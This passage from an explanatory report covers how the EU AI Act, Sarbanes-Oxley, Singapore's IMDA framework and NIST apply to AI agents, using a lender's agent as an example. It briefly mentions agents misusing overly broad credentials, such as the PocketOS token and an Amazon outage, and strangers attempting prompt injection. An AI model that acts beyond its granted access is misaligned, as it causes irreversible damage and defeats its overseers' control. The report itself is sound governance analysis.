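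An exemption covers systems that do only narrow or preparatory work, such as sorting incoming documents. A company that claims the exemption must document its reasons, and cannot claim it for a system that profiles people. *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reported that consultation on the draft ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

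### Logs, oversight and the company that uses the system

The Act divides duties between the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it. A company that builds an agent for its own use on top of a purchased model can be both.

*Article 12*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires providers to build high-risk systems that can record events automatically throughout their lifetime, in enough detail for each system's purpose. The Act does not prescribe a file format, signatures or a separate record that the agent cannot access. Kainan and Hershman conclude that none of the legal duties they reviewed provides the link they want between an agent's session and the code it produced.

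The provider must also design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, those people must be able, as far as is appropriate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse it
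- interrupt the system so that it stops in a safe state.

The legal text includes a term for over-reliance, *automation bias*, which is unusual in a law. The term covers both the approval fatigue seen with permission prompts and the more general habit of trusting a system because it has usually been right.

Article 14 does not require a person to approve every decision. It requires separate confirmation by two people only for some uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces at a distance. For other systems, human oversight has to match the system's risk, its autonomy and the setting where it is used.

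The deployer is responsible for most of the daily work. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires it to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". If the system appears to endanger people's health, safety or rights, the deployer must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, and tell people when such a system makes or assists a decision about them.

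Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. A deployer that keeps them only that long will not have them if someone disputes a decision a year later. Banks and other financial institutions must store the logs with the records that financial law already requires, which may mean keeping them longer.

### How the dates moved

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for systems on the Annex III list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It took effect six days before the Annex III duties were due to apply. Lawmakers said they delayed the duties because the technical standards companies need and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were not ready.

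The changes left the duties in Articles 12, 14 and 26 as they were but weakened the duty on staff knowledge. Companies must still take measures to help their staff understand AI, but they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level of understanding.

A system already in use before the new date is exempt from the high-risk duties unless its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption gives companies an incentive to launch early. It may not last long for an agent, because companies often replace the model, add tools or rewrite the instructions. The amending law does not specify which of these would count as a significant design change.

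A builder of high-risk agents may also have trouble getting information about the model. If a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider normally has to share technical documents and known weaknesses, unless it has clearly stated that customers must not put the system to high-risk use. A company should therefore read the supplier's terms before building a hiring or lending agent.

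### What an auditor asks about the ledger code

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Under the act, the management of a listed company must assess each year whether its internal controls are good enough to produce reliable accounts. At larger companies, an outside auditor must give an opinion on those controls. The chief executive and the finance chief also sign certificates.

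The Act affects programmers because software produces the numbers in a company's accounts, though it does not mention code review. Suppose a lender's ledger software, which records what each customer owes, wrongly adds one cent of interest a day to each of 200,000 customer accounts. Over a year, the lender would record $730,000 in interest that nobody owes. An auditor can't rely on the interest figure without being sure who changed the software.

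Auditors therefore test *IT general controls*, which cover who can access the systems used for financial reporting and how those systems are changed. To test access, an auditor gets a list of every account that can alter the ledger and checks that each one still needs that access. To test changes, the auditor gets a full list of the year's releases, picks perhaps 25, and looks for a request, test results and an approval from someone other than the author for each one.

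A sample of 25 can miss a lot. If 5% of changes lacked approval, the auditor would still have a 28% chance of finding none of them:

0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28

Approval rules are easier to audit when software enforces them. If the software blocks every unapproved release, the auditor can test the block and then check that nobody has altered or bypassed it. AS 2201, the US standard for these audits, lets auditors rely partly on earlier tests of an automated control if the control has not changed and the controls around it still work.

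When an agent writes the change, or a reviewer model approves it, an auditor would probably ask further questions.

| Usual question | If an agent wrote the change | If a reviewer model approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Who can alter the ledger software? | Does the agent have its own account, and can it release code? | Who can change the model's instructions or its approval threshold? |
| Did someone other than the author approve? | Did the approver also give the agent its task? | Does company policy allow a model to approve this change, and how often does it miss faults? |
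| Where is the evidence? | Which instructions and tools did the agent have? | Which version of the model made the decision, and what did it see? |
| Is the list of changes complete? | Does it include work the agent did under an employee's name? | Could a change reach production without going through the model? |

Unlike an ordinary block, a reviewer model can reach different decisions on the same case. One successful test is therefore weak evidence of what it will decide next, and an auditor would want to see results from many tests. A supplier's update to the model also changes the company's control, even if the company's own programmers have changed nothing.

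Official guidance does not settle whether a model can be the second approver. AS 2201 dates from 2007, long before coding agents, and focuses on whether a company's controls would prevent or catch an important error in time. A company could argue that a reviewer model is enough when an accountant also compares the ledger with bank records every month. The auditor might disagree, and the company would then have to find other evidence late in the year. Meta avoids the question by sending code that falls under the Act to a human reviewer.

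The Act does not explicitly forbid people to approve their own code. Companies separate writing code from approving it because this is a well-understood way to show an auditor that one person cannot alter the accounts unnoticed.

### Singapore's advice on agents

Singapore's framework covers many more of the failures in the earlier cases because it applies to all kinds of agents. The country's digital ministry announced it on 22 January 2026 in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), which describes the framework as guidance for organizations.

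The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, the IMDA, recommends that before building an agent, a company consider how much damage the agent could do and how likely a mistake is. An agent that can only read a database can do less damage than one that can change it, and scheduling a meeting is easier to reverse than sending an email to a customer. The likelihood of a mistake depends on how freely the agent chooses its own steps and whether it reads material from outside the company.

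The company should then give the agent only the tools and data it needs. For example, IMDA says a coding assistant that already has up-to-date documentation may not need web search. Each agent should have its own identity, tied to an accountable person, department or supervising agent. The company should also record whom the agent was acting for.

IMDA also advises against letting users give an agent more permissions than they have themselves. This limit would not have prevented Amazon's December outage, because the engineer's own permissions were too broad. IMDA acknowledges that current login systems handle agents poorly, particularly when one agent works for several people or starts other agents.

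It recommends that companies check whether suppliers offer features such as API keys with limited permissions and logs of what agents do. If a supplier doesn't, the company should choose another or give the agent a smaller job. PocketOS could not get a Railway token limited to managing web addresses, so by this advice it should have kept the broader token away from its agent.

A person should approve actions at certain checkpoints, including:

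- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data
- irreversible ones, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments
- unusual behavior, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work
- anything the user has chosen to approve personally, such as purchases above a set amount.

If a company followed this list literally, it would bring back approval fatigue, because a customer service agent sends messages all day and nobody can read each one carefully. IMDA itself accepts that continuous human oversight becomes impractical at scale. A business has to decide which messages need approval. For example, it could require approval for messages that promise a refund but not for those that give the shop's opening hours.

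Before launch, companies should test whether the agent completes whole tasks, follows policy and uses its tools correctly. They should then release it gradually and monitor it, with alerts for events such as repeated failed tool calls or attempts to access a forbidden system. Companies should also keep approval requests short and clear, train the people who answer them and regularly audit how well those people do it.

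IMDA updated the framework to version 1.5 on 20 May. The update adds case studies and advice on groups of agents, agents from other companies and automation bias, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Rajah & Tann Asia, a network of law firms, describes one case in which the software explains complex commands in plain English before a person decides. The software also monitors commands as they run and requires approval for suspicious ones, even if they were approved in advance.

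The framework's main weakness is that companies judge their own work. IMDA leaves each organization to decide how much remaining risk it can tolerate, and sets no minimum number of tests or maximum error rate. A customer or insurer could make parts of the framework binding by writing them into a contract.

### NIST's unfinished work on agents

As of December 2026, NIST does not appear to have finished any guidance specifically for AI agents. Its general AI Risk Management Framework dates from 2023, and it added a supplement on generative AI in 2024. Both are voluntary.

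In August 2025 NIST proposed adapting its catalog of security controls to AI, with separate versions for single agents and groups of agents. In February 2026 it started an initiative on standards for agents. Companies can already use the catalog's existing controls, which include least privilege and separation of duties. US federal agencies have to apply the catalog to their systems, and their suppliers may have to as well. A company that advertises that its agents meet a "NIST agent standard" would need to specify which document it means.

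### One lender, three activities

Suppose a lender whose shares trade in New York offers personal loans in Ireland. It has built an agent that answers customers' questions, rejects some loan applications, and edits its ledger's code.

When AI answers customers' questions, the lender must make sure they know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. This duty applies now. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, notes in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the July delay did not cover it. Answering questions is not a high-risk use, but the lender may still have to honor a wrong answer, as Air Canada did.

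*Rejecting applications.* An agent that judges whether a person can repay a loan is high-risk, so from December 2027 the lender will need the logs, the oversight and the notice to applicants. The lender must also assess the system's effects on people's rights before using it. The Act exempts fraud detection from the high-risk category. The draft guidelines also exclude loans to companies, even if the owner personally backs the loan.

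The lender has to involve people in these decisions before 2027. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone. It gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Where the law allows such a decision, the lender generally has to let the applicant ask for a person to step in. A newer EU directive on consumer credit, due to apply from 20 November 2026, gives applicants a right to an explanation and a human review when a lender assesses them automatically.

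Sarbanes-Oxley applies when the agent edits the ledger code, because the lender uses the ledger to prepare the accounts it files with the SEC. The AI Act's high-risk duties do not normally apply to this work. An auditor will want to see who approved each change and whether the agent could release code by itself. The evidence has to cover the whole financial year, so keeping logs for only six months would not be enough.

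| | Answers questions | Rejects personal loans | Edits ledger code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding now | AI Act's notice duty; ordinary law on false statements | GDPR; national laws under the credit directive | Sarbanes-Oxley |
| Binding later | Nothing further in the AI Act | AI Act's high-risk duties, December 2027 | Nothing further in the AI Act |
| What a person must do | Approve no particular answer | Oversee the system, and review a decision when an applicant has the right to ask | In practice, approve changes as someone other than the author |
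| Singapore's advice | Limit what the agent can promise | Approve high-stakes decisions | Approve high-stakes changes; run code in isolation |

The lender would do better to build three separate agents. The Irish law firm William Fry's *High risk AI in financial services* explains that a system with several functions is high-risk as a whole if any one function is. If one agent does everything, the lender may have to apply the high-risk duties even to the agent's answers about opening hours. Separate agents also let the lender keep ledger credentials away from the agent that talks to strangers, who may try prompt injection.

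The agents have to be separate in practice. If the question-answering agent asks applicants about their income and passes on a summary that influences the decision, it would count as part of the lending system under the Commission's draft. A form checker that only returns unsigned applications would have a better claim to the exemption, as long as it does not profile anyone.

### Can one person approve everything?

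Suppose an employee of the lender has to confirm 600 rejections in an eight-hour day, which leaves 48 seconds for each, and confirms them all. The lender can name the person who approved each decision, but a skeptic would object that human oversight has become a formality.

The AI Act's rules on human oversight set no minimum time per decision and no share of errors that a reviewer has to catch. Deployers may organize oversight as they like within the provider's instructions. The duty on automation bias is mild, because the provider only has to *enable* people to remain aware of it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, discusses how hard this duty would be to enforce and finds that the focus on providers neglects other causes of over-reliance, such as the setting in which people work.

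Awareness alone is unlikely to help much, since Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even though they knew they were being evaluated.

But other parts of the Act, taken together, make it difficult for the lender to defend approving everything unread. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively, which includes understanding its output and overriding it. Article 26 requires those people to have competence, authority and support. An employee who cannot open the applicant's file in 48 seconds does not have enough support, and one whose manager complains about every reversal has little authority. No regulator has tested this reading, because the duties do not apply yet.

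Data protection regulators warn against token human involvement in their guidance on the GDPR, and ask for a person with the authority and competence to change the decision. A lender that relies on its 600 confirmations to avoid the GDPR's limits on automated decisions is therefore taking a legal risk today.

*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organizational chart is not enough to prove that the oversight was real. It recommends recording who reviews, what they may decide, what makes them intervene and what happens when the system behaves abnormally. The article was written for the old August 2026 deadline, but its advice still fits Article 26.

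Ordinary logs may not contain this information. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors miss failures in how people and AI systems share the work. The lender's log could show the applicant's data, the agent's rejection and the employee's click, but not whether the employee opened the file.

The number of reversals is useful but hard to interpret. If 2% of the agent's 600 daily rejections are wrong, an attentive reviewer should reverse about 12 a day. One who reverses none in 20 working days has let about 240 mistakes through. But the lender doesn't know the true error rate, and a reviewer may reverse nothing because the agent is nearly always right.

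To find out, the lender can add made-up applications with definite mistakes to the queue, a test similar to the audits that IMDA recommends. If a reviewer catches 6 of 40, the lender knows that the check catches about 15% of mistakes of that kind. It can then give the reviewer fewer cases or better information and measure again. Some of the mistakes should be subtle, such as a monthly payslip that the agent counted as yearly income. Otherwise, a reviewer who catches only missing signatures could pass the test and still miss mistakes that deny people loans they should have had.
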